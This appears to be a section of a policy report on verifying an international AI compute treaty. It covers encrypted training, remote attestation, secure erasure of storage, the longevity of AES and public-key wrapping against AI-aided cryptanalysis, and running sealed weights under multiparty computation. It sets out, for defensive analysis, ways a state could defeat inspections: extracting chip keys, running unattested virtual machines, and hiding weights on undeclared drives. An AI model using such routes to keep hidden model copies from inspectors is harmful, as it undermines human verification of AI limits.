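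Owners' temptation to keep a copy depends partly on the limit itself, and it is strongest under the strictest agreements. If the parties hold everyone at today's level for decades, a hidden model from above the limit could stay ahead throughout. Lawful models will eventually overtake the hidden one if the parties raise the limit as safeguards improve.

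## Encrypting weights from the start of training and proving that machines were wiped

An owner can hide a plaintext copy of the weights only if it has had access to the plaintext. For new models, the parties could prevent this by requiring developers to train on chips that encrypt the weights before they leave the chip. For machines that have already held plaintext, computer scientists have devised proofs of secure erasure, which are protocols for proving that a device has overwritten its memory.

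### How a chip reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot look into. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that in current products the processor usually encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, using a key that it generates and that no software can read. Someone who controls the operating system therefore sees only ciphertext.

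Encryption alone doesn't tell an outsider which program is running inside. For that, the chip uses remote attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and certifies it.
2. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software in turn and adds the result to a record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed.
3. The outsider sends the machine a random number. The chip returns a report with that number and the record, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer's certificate. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.
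4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the record with the hash of a program that it has read and approved.
5. If everything matches, the outsider sends its secret, such as a decryption key, through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.

AI accelerators have their own keys and reports, so someone checking a training cluster needs a valid report from every accelerator and every ordinary processor.

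A valid report shows which program the machine started, but not that the program is safe. The parties have to read the source code, then build the program themselves to confirm that its hash matches the approved one. Also, if the program reads a settings file that the chip didn't hash, the operator can change what the program does without changing the report. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of flaw when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI.

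### Training a model without seeing its weights

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt them. Several parties might have to approve a release jointly. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, a proposal for adding secure processors to AI chips, suggests letting chips export weights only in encrypted form.

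Combined with split-key custody, a training run could go as follows:

1. The key holders generate a joint key, as they would for sealing, and put its public half into the training program. All of them read and approve the program.
2. They choose a random number together, and the program derives the model's starting weights from it.
3. Each chip attests that it is running the approved program, and only then receives the keys it needs to exchange data with the others.
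4. To save a checkpoint, the chips encrypt it with a fresh data key, wrap that key with the joint key, and write only ciphertext to disk.
5. When training ends, they save the final weights in the same way, and the operator cuts the power to clear their memory.

The model is then encrypted from the moment it exists. Step 2, the random start, matters because an owner could otherwise begin with a capable model that it already had in plaintext, and that model might do nearly as much as the finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, also recommends a random start, but to stop developers from passing off one large training run as several small ones.

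Restarting from a checkpoint after a crash would require a quorum of key holders. A long training run may stop many times, and officials in several capitals could hardly convene each time. The program could instead separately wrap a copy of each data key with a restart key that the training chips hold. But until the chips destroy the restart key, anyone who extracts it can open the checkpoints without the quorum.

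The restart key also has to survive a power cut. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for protected memory that keeps such values when a chip loses power, and suggests putting ordinary flash memory inside a secure enclosure. Since flash can retain old copies of the key, the parties should incinerate that memory after the run.

Researchers could still train and test models on these chips, because the approved program can return scores and answers without revealing the weights. They would also keep the training data and the program, so they could try to repeat the run elsewhere, but they would need as much computing as before.

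An agreement would have to require encrypted training for models below the treaty threshold too, because if the threshold were later lowered to cover them, it would be too late to start encrypting.

### Weights that only certain chips can decrypt

Scher and Thiergart describe the simpler option of encrypting a finished model with the public keys of the chips that will run it. Only those chips have the matching private keys, so if no plaintext copy exists, inspectors who know the chips' locations know everywhere the model can run. The owner can still run the model on those chips at any time, because using it doesn't require a quorum.

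The chips would need private keys and trusted execution environments. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of such environments as medium and expected them to take one to four years. A medium rating means that the technology needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably supply in a year. Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in these estimates, which assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They thought chip-bound encryption was unlikely to survive a physical attack on the chips without substantial hardening.

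Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues found in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* that locking a model to authorised chips is feasible against an attacker who has its parameters and design but no such chip. Some of their methods make a locked model slower or less accurate, and others tie it cryptographically to unique properties of the authorised hardware. These locks could help against a thief, but the owner of an over-threshold model would probably have the authorised chips.

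### What protection costs in speed

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, with and without confidential computing. For a model with 41 billion weights, a training step took 15.8 seconds with the protection and 13.95 seconds without it, a slowdown of 13%. A model of similar size that uses only part of its network at a time slowed by 11%. The largest slowdown was 24%, when they trained the first model with less precise numbers.

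The slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between chips, while the calculations ran at full speed. With a 13% slowdown, a 100-day run would take 113 days, which a developer could tolerate. Saving encrypted checkpoints would add little time. Each chip can send out encrypted data at about 10 gigabytes a second, so eight chips could save a terabyte of weights in roughly 13 seconds.

Frontier training takes thousands of servers that constantly exchange data. On the machine that Asad and Grunseid tested, switching on protection stops AI chips from sending data directly to the network. The data must go through the main processor instead, and they did not measure the effect on performance. A new standard should eventually let encrypted data take the direct route, but their hardware did not yet support it.

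Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system extends protection to a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Nvidia describes it as the first trusted execution environment at that scale, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection inside the rack. The system has entered production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. A run on 10,000 of these chips would still need 139 racks, with heavy traffic between them. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the overhead for a whole rack or a cluster of racks, so the 10% to 13% from a single server is a poor guide to the overhead a frontier developer would face.

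### When the owner has the hardware

Most customers for this technology rent computers from a cloud company and want to hide their data from its staff. The company's cameras and locked cages make it harder for a rogue employee to tamper with a chip. But under a treaty, the suspect may own the building and the cameras, and can take chips to a laboratory for as long as it likes.

Since 2025, researchers with physical access have defeated this kind of protection on commercial chips. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that trusted execution environments were never meant to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. MIRI notes that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a private key, and Gloria Z considers key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state.

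One extracted key might be enough to expose the weights, because an owner who has it can sign a valid report for a machine running some other program, and the rest of the cluster would then give that machine the restart key. The parties could limit the damage by giving each chip a key to only its own slice of the weights. To collect a terabyte from H100s, the owner would then have to break at least thirteen of them, which is harder but still feasible for a state that has thousands to practise on.

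As Gloria Z points out, whoever can certify keys can produce a valid report without having a chip, so a chip's manufacturer wouldn't need to break one. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so China would have little reason to accept their word about an American model. Parties could require certificates from several countries, or use chips that derive their keys from tiny random differences in their own silicon, so that the manufacturer doesn't choose the key.

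Even an accurate attestation report may cover only part of what a machine is doing, because an operator can start a second, unattested virtual machine on the same hardware. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 100 days. Inspectors therefore have to account for the chips' whole capacity, or the owner could train a second model without encryption.

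*AI Security Priorities* proposes a sturdier device called a secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the computation on them inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, with no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface. The proposal is mainly about running models, and a module that only runs a finished model would do nothing about copies made while thousands of other chips were training it.

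Another approach secures the building as well as the chips. In a design by Cankaya and colleagues, devices on every data cable record a hash of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors can later pick any hash, demand the data behind it, and have a secure facility check that data against the rules. A gateway removes signals that someone might hide in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

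An owner who had defeated the chips' security would still have to get a terabyte of data past the inspectors. The owner could carry it out instead of sending it over the network, so guards would have to search people and equipment too. Scher and Thiergart give keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them a medium rating and a timeline of one to five years. They add that the security has to hold against the country operating the site. This combination seems more promising than relying on chips alone, because inspectors can examine walls, cables and doors more easily than the inside of a processor.

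### Filling a memory so that nothing else fits

Inspectors who know a device's full memory capacity can rule out a hidden copy by filling the whole memory with other data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) used this idea to clear malware from cheap sensors.

In the simplest version, the verifier sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold, and the device sends them all back. The device cannot compress random data, so if it keeps 100 bits of something else, it has no room for 100 of the random bits and must guess them. Its chance of guessing them all correctly is about 1 in 10^30.

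Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short code calculated from the data. They use a message authentication code, which is like a hash but also depends on a key, and the key is the last bits the verifier sends. The device must therefore store all the data before it can begin the calculation. With an ordinary hash, it could do the calculation as the data arrived and discard each piece. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest version of the calculation took another 28.

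This protocol requires the device to have no contact with any other machine during the test, and it assumes that nobody has modified the hardware, for instance by adding memory that the verifier doesn't know about. It needs no strict time limit, because extra time doesn't help a device that has nowhere else to put the data.

*One-Time Computable Self-erasing Functions* (Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs, 2011) reduced the data the verifier has to send. The verifier sends only a short random number, from which the device computes a table that fills its memory. Each entry in the table is a hash of earlier entries. The verifier then asks for a few entries within a short time limit. A device that kept the whole table can look them up, but one that discarded some entries to make room for a hidden file has to recompute any that are missing, along with the missing entries they depend on, and runs out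 of time.

The security proof treats this as a game in which each pebble marks an entry that the device has stored. The player can place a pebble on an entry only if the entries it depends on already have pebbles. A device with too little free memory has fewer pebbles, which limits what it can compute. The drawback is that the work of building the table grows with the square of the memory (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, 2025).

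### A terabyte in ten petabytes

If an owner declares 10 petabytes of storage on 500 drives of 20 terabytes each, a one-terabyte model would take up 0.01% of that space. To rule out the model's presence, inspectors must establish that random data fills more than 99.99% of the storage.

Some erasure protocols guarantee far too little erasure to rule out a surviving copy of the model. Gil-Pons and colleagues mention one that provably erases only 1/32 of a device's memory, which here would leave 9.7 petabytes unaccounted for. They also give an example for a more recent group of protocols, with a guarantee of 90%. That would still leave one petabyte, enough for 1,000 copies of the model.

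Filling memory with a computed table guarantees full erasure but would take far too long. If half a megabyte took one second, 10 petabytes would take 4 × 10^20 seconds at the same speed. A computer a billion times faster would still need nearly 13,000 years.

Sending random data is practical. The inspectors' computer could generate the data from a secret seed, so it wouldn't need to store 10 petabytes itself, and write to all 500 drives at once. At 250 megabytes a second per drive, this would take about 22 hours. All the drives have to be full at the same time, because if inspectors tested them one by one, the owner could move the model from an untested drive to one that had already passed.

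The inspectors can request randomly chosen blocks, without telling the owner in advance which ones, instead of reading everything back. If the owner left 0.01% of the space unfilled to keep the model, each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing there. By the formula Perito and Tsudik use for spot checks, the chance that at least one of t requests lands there is 1 − 0.9999^t.

| Blocks requested | Chance of catching a 1-terabyte file | Chance of catching a half-terabyte compressed copy |
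|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 46,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 92,000 | 99.99% | 99% |

At 10 milliseconds per request, a single queue of 46,000 requests would take less than eight minutes.

Inspectors can excuse only a few faults, though. If they attribute one missing block in every 10,000 to wear, the missing blocks could hold the whole model. A single dead drive is 0.2% of the storage, enough for twenty copies, so the parties should burn any drive that doesn't respond. Flash drives are a bigger problem because they have spare memory that the random data might never reach. If that memory were an extra 7%, it would total 700 terabytes.

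### Help from another machine

A device can cheat easily if another machine does the work for it, as *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) acknowledges. In the 10-petabyte example, the owner could send one terabyte of the random data to an undeclared drive and fetch blocks from it when asked for them. Newer protocols guard against distant helpers by timing each question and answer, since no signal travels faster than light.

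Timing works less well for large drives. A hard disk may take 10 milliseconds to find a block, long enough for a signal in an optical fibre to travel about 1,000 kilometres and back. A quick answer wouldn't show whether the data came from the declared drive or from a faster one in another city. Inspectors would do better to unplug the outside cables and search the room for hidden equipment. If the cluster has to stay connected, they could monitor the cables with a recording system like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose.

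Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. All seven protocols were feasible, though slower devices sometimes took several seconds, and none was best in every setting. There seems to be no published version for AI accelerators or data centres. Gloria Z describes the closest idea, a way to check which model a chip has loaded. A verifier requests a quick calculation on data that should be in the chip's memory, and the result arrives too late if the chip has to fetch the data from elsewhere. If the required data filled the memory, a chip that passed the test would have no room for anything else.

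Proof-of-erasure protocols also aim to remove malware, not to prevent a laboratory from recovering old data. For drives that held a frontier model, burning is usually better because it destroys the data even if the owner has tampered with the drive. A proof of erasure is more useful for large storage systems that the owner needs to keep, if inspectors can establish how much memory those systems actually contain.

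| Remedy | What it can establish | Machines covered | Main assumptions | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted training | The owner never had this model in plaintext | Every chip used in the run | Nobody extracts a key, forges a report or leaks the plaintext | Protection available for servers and racks, but not secure against a state |
| Chip-bound decryption | The encrypted weights can run only on named chips | The named chips | Those chips keep their private keys secret, and no plaintext copy exists | Needs hardened chips |
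| Erasure by sending random data | No room was left for the weights during the test | Devices presented for testing | Known capacity, unmodified hardware and no outside help | Tested on sensors and microcontrollers |
| Erasure by computing a table | No room was left for the weights during the test | Devices presented for testing | The same, plus a strict time limit | Tested on microcontrollers, too slow for large storage |

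An owner with an existing model could pass either erasure test on all 500 declared drives and still have the weights on an undeclared drive.

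## How long the encryption has to hold

Destroying the key leaves the ciphertext in place, and the owner or a thief may have copies of it that inspectors don't know about. The weights stay erased only as long as nobody can decrypt those copies without the key. NIST requires companies that discard old drives to use strong encryption, but sealed weights may have to stay unreadable for decades, even to states that can keep a copy until they find a way to decrypt it.

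An attacker could try to break the symmetric cipher that encrypts the weights, most likely AES with the 256-bit data key. If the parties wrapped the data key with a joint public key, the attacker could attack the wrapping instead. Anyone who can compute the private key from the public one can unwrap the data key and decrypt the weights without breaking AES, even if every holder has destroyed its share.

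### The cipher on the weights

AES has been an American standard since 2001. It scrambles each 16-byte block of data by repeating a series of steps, called a round, 10 times with a 128-bit key or 14 times with a 256-bit key. Nobody has published an attack on the full cipher that is much faster than trying every key.

A quantum computer could search for the key faster, using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. The attacker needs a way to recognise the right key, such as a standard header at the start of the weights file. Every key is equally likely to be read out at first, and each step makes the right key slightly more likely. After about as many steps as the square root of the number of keys, the attacker is almost certain to read out the right one. For a 256-bit key, this reduces 2^256 trials to about 2^128 steps.

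A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm at a billion steps a second would still need about 10^22 years to find a 256-bit key. Adding machines helps less than it would in an ordinary search, because a million of them would finish only a thousand times sooner. Those million machines could find a 128-bit key in about seven months. No quantum computer comes near these speeds, but using the longer key takes the parties almost no extra effort. Computer scientists proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's by testing keys alone, so a faster attack would have to exploit the structure of AES.

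AI models have begun to look for such attacks. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a version of AES-128 weakened from 10 rounds to 7. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still takes about 2^89 operations. The attacker must also get someone to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) blocks of the attacker's choice under the secret key. A sealed terabyte contains about 6 × 10^10 blocks, and a later thief would have chosen none of them.

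A thief who steals an encrypted file usually has only the ciphertext. In *Multi-Diagonal Truncated Differentials and Ciphertext-Only Attacks on Reduced-Round AES*, Kara and Balıkçı (2026) show that an attacker in that position can recover the key from six rounds of AES, for every key size, if the encrypted data is English text in a standard encoding. A weights file has different statistical patterns, and full AES-256 has 14 rounds.

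These results leave AES-256 with a wide margin, but margins can shrink abruptly. The best previously published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. Anthropic's model found an attack on the same 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), expects symmetric ciphers to hold up better than public-key methods. A public-key method needs a tidy mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and an attacker may find another shortcut. Symmetric ciphers don't need that structure, so their designers can make them as messy as they like. AES is a symmetric cipher, so this is a reason for confidence in it, but nobody has proved it secure.

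The parties could hedge by using two unrelated ciphers with independent keys. If each cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits that the machine combines bit by bit with the file, an attacker who breaks one cipher must still break the other. The key holders would have 64 bytes to split instead of 32.

### The wrapped key

RSA, the oldest public-key method in wide use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. On 19 September 2026, Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, announced the factors of an 896-bit number from a well-known set of challenges (*RSA-896*, Weis 2026). Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026). Another researcher had factored the 862-bit RSA-260 16 days earlier.

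Both records came from better engineering of a known method. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) uses the standard formula for that method to estimate that a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, is about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to break than RSA-896. At Weis's rate, that would take a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million GPUs. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents made attacks on old 1,024-bit keys cheaper in November, but 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

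Quantum computers threaten RSA far more than AES. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, factors large numbers efficiently, and it also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which has largely replaced RSA. In 2019, researchers estimated that a machine would need about 20 million imperfect quantum bits to factor a 2,048-bit number. By 2025, the estimate had fallen below a million. No such machine exists yet, but a data key wrapped with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would be exposed as soon as someone built one.

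Elliptic curves may not last even that long. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly disclosed on 5 December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) guesses from the wording of official documents that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought" and that RSA is at best a stopgap. This fits the advice of Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai,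 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The NSA also warned that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available." An owner could do the same with its own sealed model. It would need the ciphertext, the wrapped data key and the joint public key, and it might have all three after the ceremony. The disguised secrets that holders publish for Feldman's check carry a similar risk. If the parties used a 256-bit curve for that check and Valsorda is right, an attacker may not need a quantum computer to recover the secrets.

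Post-quantum wrapping looks sounder, though it is newer. NIST's main standard for it, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of structured lattice that ML-KEM uses. CIRG is a panel of cryptographers that reviews reported breaks. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack needs far more computation than older ones at the sizes used in practice. Even against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

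The result implies that enlarging the structured parts of the lattice would increase security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM keeps those parts at a fixed size and becomes stronger by using more of them. CIRG still expects improvements to the attack soon, and doesn't know whether they will threaten ML-KEM. Its footnotes also mention new attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

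CIRG recommends the highest security level, combinations of methods based on different mathematics, and systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken method. Replacement won't help with sealed weights, since the owner may already have copied the old wrapped key, but combining methods will. The parties can split the data key into two random numbers that add up to it and wrap each with a different method, so an attacker has to break both. They could also use unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack. These are less efficient, but that hardly matters for wrapping a single 32-byte key.

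### The fall of HAWK

Anthropic's other main result in July was an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard that experts had reviewed for two years. Claude, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found a useful symmetry in HAWK's lattice after about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The attack reduced the work needed to recover a private key for the smallest version, the test challenge HAWK-256, from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. It ran in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength. Longer keys would take away much of HAWK's efficiency, its main attraction, and Green thought the attack had very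 likely ended its chances of becoming a standard.

A digital signature shows who approved a message but doesn't hide its contents, so breaking a signature scheme doesn't expose an encrypted file. In split-key custody, the chips' attestation reports and the records of the ceremony are signed. Someone who could forge those signatures on the day of sealing might pass off a rigged machine as an approved one. A forgery ten years later could confuse the records but would not decrypt the weights.

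The attack is more worrying as a precedent. Green points out that it combined well-known tools and needed no new mathematics, so human experts could have found it. Other young public-key schemes, including those that could wrap a data key, may have similar flaws.

| Result in 2026 | Part of the design it touches | Effect on a file sealed with AES-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK (July) | Signatures on reports and records | None |
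| Faster attack on 7-round AES-128 (July) | The cipher on the weights | None, because the full cipher has 14 rounds |
| Factoring of RSA-896 (September) | A data key wrapped with RSA | None if the RSA key has at least 2,048 bits |
| Quantum algorithm for structured lattices (November) | A data key wrapped with ML-KEM | None at present sizes |
| Undisclosed weaknesses (December) | Probably a data key wrapped with elliptic curves, and Feldman's published values | Could expose the data key |

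The parties can avoid most of these risks by leaving out public-key encryption. The sealing machine has the whole data key in its memory, so it could split the key with Shamir's scheme and write each share to a small device. Officials would carry the devices home, because an adversary could record shares sent over a network and decrypt them later. The parties could check the shares with Pedersen's method, whose published values reveal nothing about the secret, even to a quantum computer. The file's secrecy would then depend on the cipher and on how well the holders guarded their shares.

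### Splitting the weights file itself

The parties can also split the weights file itself instead of encrypting it and splitting the key. With two holders, a machine generates random data as long as the file and combines it with the file using XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. One holder keeps the random data and the other keeps the result.

Suppose the file is 1011 and the random data is 0110. The XOR of the two is 1101, and XORing 1101 with 0110 gives back 1011. Someone who holds only 1101 can't tell which of the 16 possible four-bit files it came from, because each file would give 1101 with exactly one random string, and all the strings are equally likely. The same is true of a terabyte file. If either holder destroys its piece, no future computer or mathematical discovery will let the other recover the file.

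This kind of secrecy requires extra storage. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that it needs a random key at least as long as the message. Similarly, when the parties apply Shamir's scheme to the file block by block, each share is as large as the file, so nine shares of a 1-terabyte model take up nine terabytes. Each holder needs only a portable drive, which is a trivial expense compared with training the model.

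Large shares also make it harder for an owner to secretly keep access during sealing. There is no 32-byte data key for a dishonest machine to leak, so the owner would have to smuggle out about a terabyte. This holds only if the random data is random. A rigged machine could expand a short seed into a terabyte of random-looking data, and an owner who knew the seed could reproduce it. Each party should therefore bring its own drive of random data, and the machine should combine them all.

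Shares of the weights are harder to look after than shares of a key, however. A holder can engrave a 32-byte key share on a metal plate, but it has to move a terabyte share of the weights to a new drive every few years and destroy the old one. Spare copies are also more dangerous. Anyone may store the ciphertext when the weights are encrypted, but here every stored piece is a share, and a stray copy of one could undo the erasure. The parties could encrypt the weights before splitting them, so that a thief who collected a quorum of shares would still have only AES ciphertext.

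Archivists have wanted the same protection for records that must stay private longer than anyone can trust a cipher. In 2007, Mark Storer and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz described POTSHARDS, an archive that splits records into pieces and spreads them among independently run sites instead of encrypting them. In 2017, researchers in Germany and Japan presented LINCOS, which combines Shamir's scheme with regular refreshes of the shares. It sends the shares over links protected by quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to detect eavesdroppers. Both systems aim mainly to keep records readable for their owners, whereas a treaty would use the same mathematics to give rivals the power to destroy the data.

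### How soon someone could retrain the model

The encryption needs to hold only while opening the file is easier than building an equally capable model. If the sealed model took C operations to train, training runs are limited to L operations, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then an equally capable model can be trained within the limit after log(C/L) / log(r) years.

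The compute needed to match a model trained with 10^27 FLOP must fall a thousandfold to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. This takes 6.3 years if the requirement falls threefold a year and 1.7 years if it falls sixtyfold, the two ends of the range Barnett cites. The draft leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored, and a run that small would be able to reach the same capability a few years later.

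| Compute used to train the sealed model | Years to 10^24 FLOP at 3× a year | Years to 10^24 FLOP at 60× a year | Years to 10^22 FLOP at 3× a year | Years to 10^22 FLOP at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 2.8 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 8.4 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 3.4 |

These figures extrapolate past trends, and a new model would not have the same weights as the old one. But an agreement is meant to limit capabilities, and a rival with an equally capable model has little reason to spend years breaking AES. The full cipher has already lasted 25 years, much longer than any period in the table. If research continues at close to its recent pace, the sealed file will lose most of its importance long before anyone is likely to decrypt it.

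A treaty body could keep retraining illegal by lowering the compute limit as methods improved. Retraining would still become easier to hide, because each improvement reduces the number of chips a secret run needs. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on AI algorithms as well as training. If such restrictions slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would be 17 years before a 10^24 FLOP training run could match a 10^27 FLOP model. At 1.1-fold a year, it would be 72 years. Barnett expects these restrictions to be hard to verify, since a state may refuse to open its classified research programmes. He also thinks they would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

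The more effective the restrictions on AI research are, the longer the encryption has to hold. Those restrictions would not stop mathematicians, or AI models that the agreement still allows, from attacking ciphers. For a pause of a few years, AES-256 with hand-carried key shares should be enough. If the parties expect to limit AI capabilities for several decades, splitting the file itself would protect against a break in the cipher for little extra effort.

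## Opening, running and destroying sealed weights under rival key holders

Once the parties have sealed a model, they can leave it alone, open it or destroy it. In principle they can also run it without reassembling the weights, although this is still far too slow for a frontier model. The key holders have conflicting interests, so some may do better by refusing, stalling or cheating.

### Opening the weights

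The parties might open a model because they have raised the treaty threshold and the model is now lawful. In that case they can return it to its owner. The owner provides a machine and a quorum sends its shares to that machine, so the other holders never need to see the plaintext.

Opening the weights temporarily, for example to test a safety method, is harder because the parties intend to seal the model again. While the test runs, the plaintext weights and the data key are both on a machine, so someone could again copy them. Before sealing, only the owner and its partners could easily copy the weights, but a rival that helps run the test also gets a chance to do so.

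The host government could also send soldiers to seize the machine halfway through the test. If the host is the model's owner, it has little reason to do this if it secretly kept a copy, but more reason if it sealed the model honestly. A neutral country with guards from several states would be a safer site.

The parties can take the same precautions when opening the model as when sealing it, but a data key that leaks during a test stays dangerous after they reseal the model. If each opening has a 2% chance of leaking the weights or the key, the chance of at least one leak over ten openings is about 18%, so the parties should fit their tests into as few sessions as possible.

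### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate with secret numbers that none of them can see. Each party holds a share of every number, and only the final result is revealed. For a sealed model, the secret numbers would be the weights and the result would be the model's answer.

The holders would need shares of the weights themselves, which they already have if they split the file instead of encrypting it. If they encrypted it, they could jointly compute the keystream from their key shares and keep the decrypted weights split into shares.

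A model mostly adds and multiplies. To add two shared numbers, each holder adds its own shares. To multiply them, the holders need random numbers prepared in advance, a method the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991. Suppose two holders share a weight w = 11 and an input x = 7, using whole numbers that wrap round at 17. They also have shares of two random numbers, a = 6 and b = 9, and of their product c, which is 54 and wraps to 3.

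The holders publish their shares of w − a and x − b. Everyone can now see that d = w − a = 5 and that e = x − b = −2, which wraps to 15. These values reveal nothing about w or x, because nobody knows a or b. The product is then:

w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e = 3 + 45 + 90 + 75 = 213

This wraps to 9, as does 11 × 7 = 77. Each holder can calculate its share of the answer alone, because d and e are public and it has shares of a, b and c. The holders need fresh random numbers for the next multiplication.

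Language models also use steps that are not plain multiplication, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. These steps take many rounds of messages and usually account for most of the overhead, according to Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. They reviewed 62 systems that use multiparty computation, homomorphic encryption (calculation on encrypted data) or both. The largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024.

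Das and colleagues projected the running time of larger models from the published results. The table gives the time to produce one token (a word or part of a word).

| System | 7 to 13 billion weights | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 6.4 minutes |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
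| BumbleBee: two parties | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, one query at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An ordinary server produces a token from a 70-billion-weight model in tens of milliseconds. At the projected speeds for a 405-billion-weight model, a 1,000-token answer would take more than four days with SIGMA and more than three months with PUMA. The PUMA figure excludes the time to process the prompt. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, puts PUMA at about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-weight model.

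The SIGMA figures leave out the random numbers that have to be prepared, which would take up about 4.9 terabytes per token for the largest model, or nearly five petabytes for the 1,000-token answer. SIGMA relies on a dealer to prepare them. The dealer knows the numbers that hide the secrets, so it could expose the weights by colluding with one of the parties. Rivals without a dealer they all trust would have to generate the numbers jointly, which would add overhead.

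*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made this method somewhat faster. On a LLaMA model with eight billion weights, one pass took 6.2 seconds for an input of 16 tokens and 10.6 seconds for 64, which was 5% to 17% faster than SIGMA. Each pass used 83 to 160 gigabytes of single-use material prepared in advance. By default the system hides the user's input but treats the weights as public, so a sealed model would probably run more slowly.

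*Federated Inference* (2026) found that, in tests on very small networks, going from two parties to five raised the delay from a fraction of a second to several seconds, not counting the time messages take to travel between sites.

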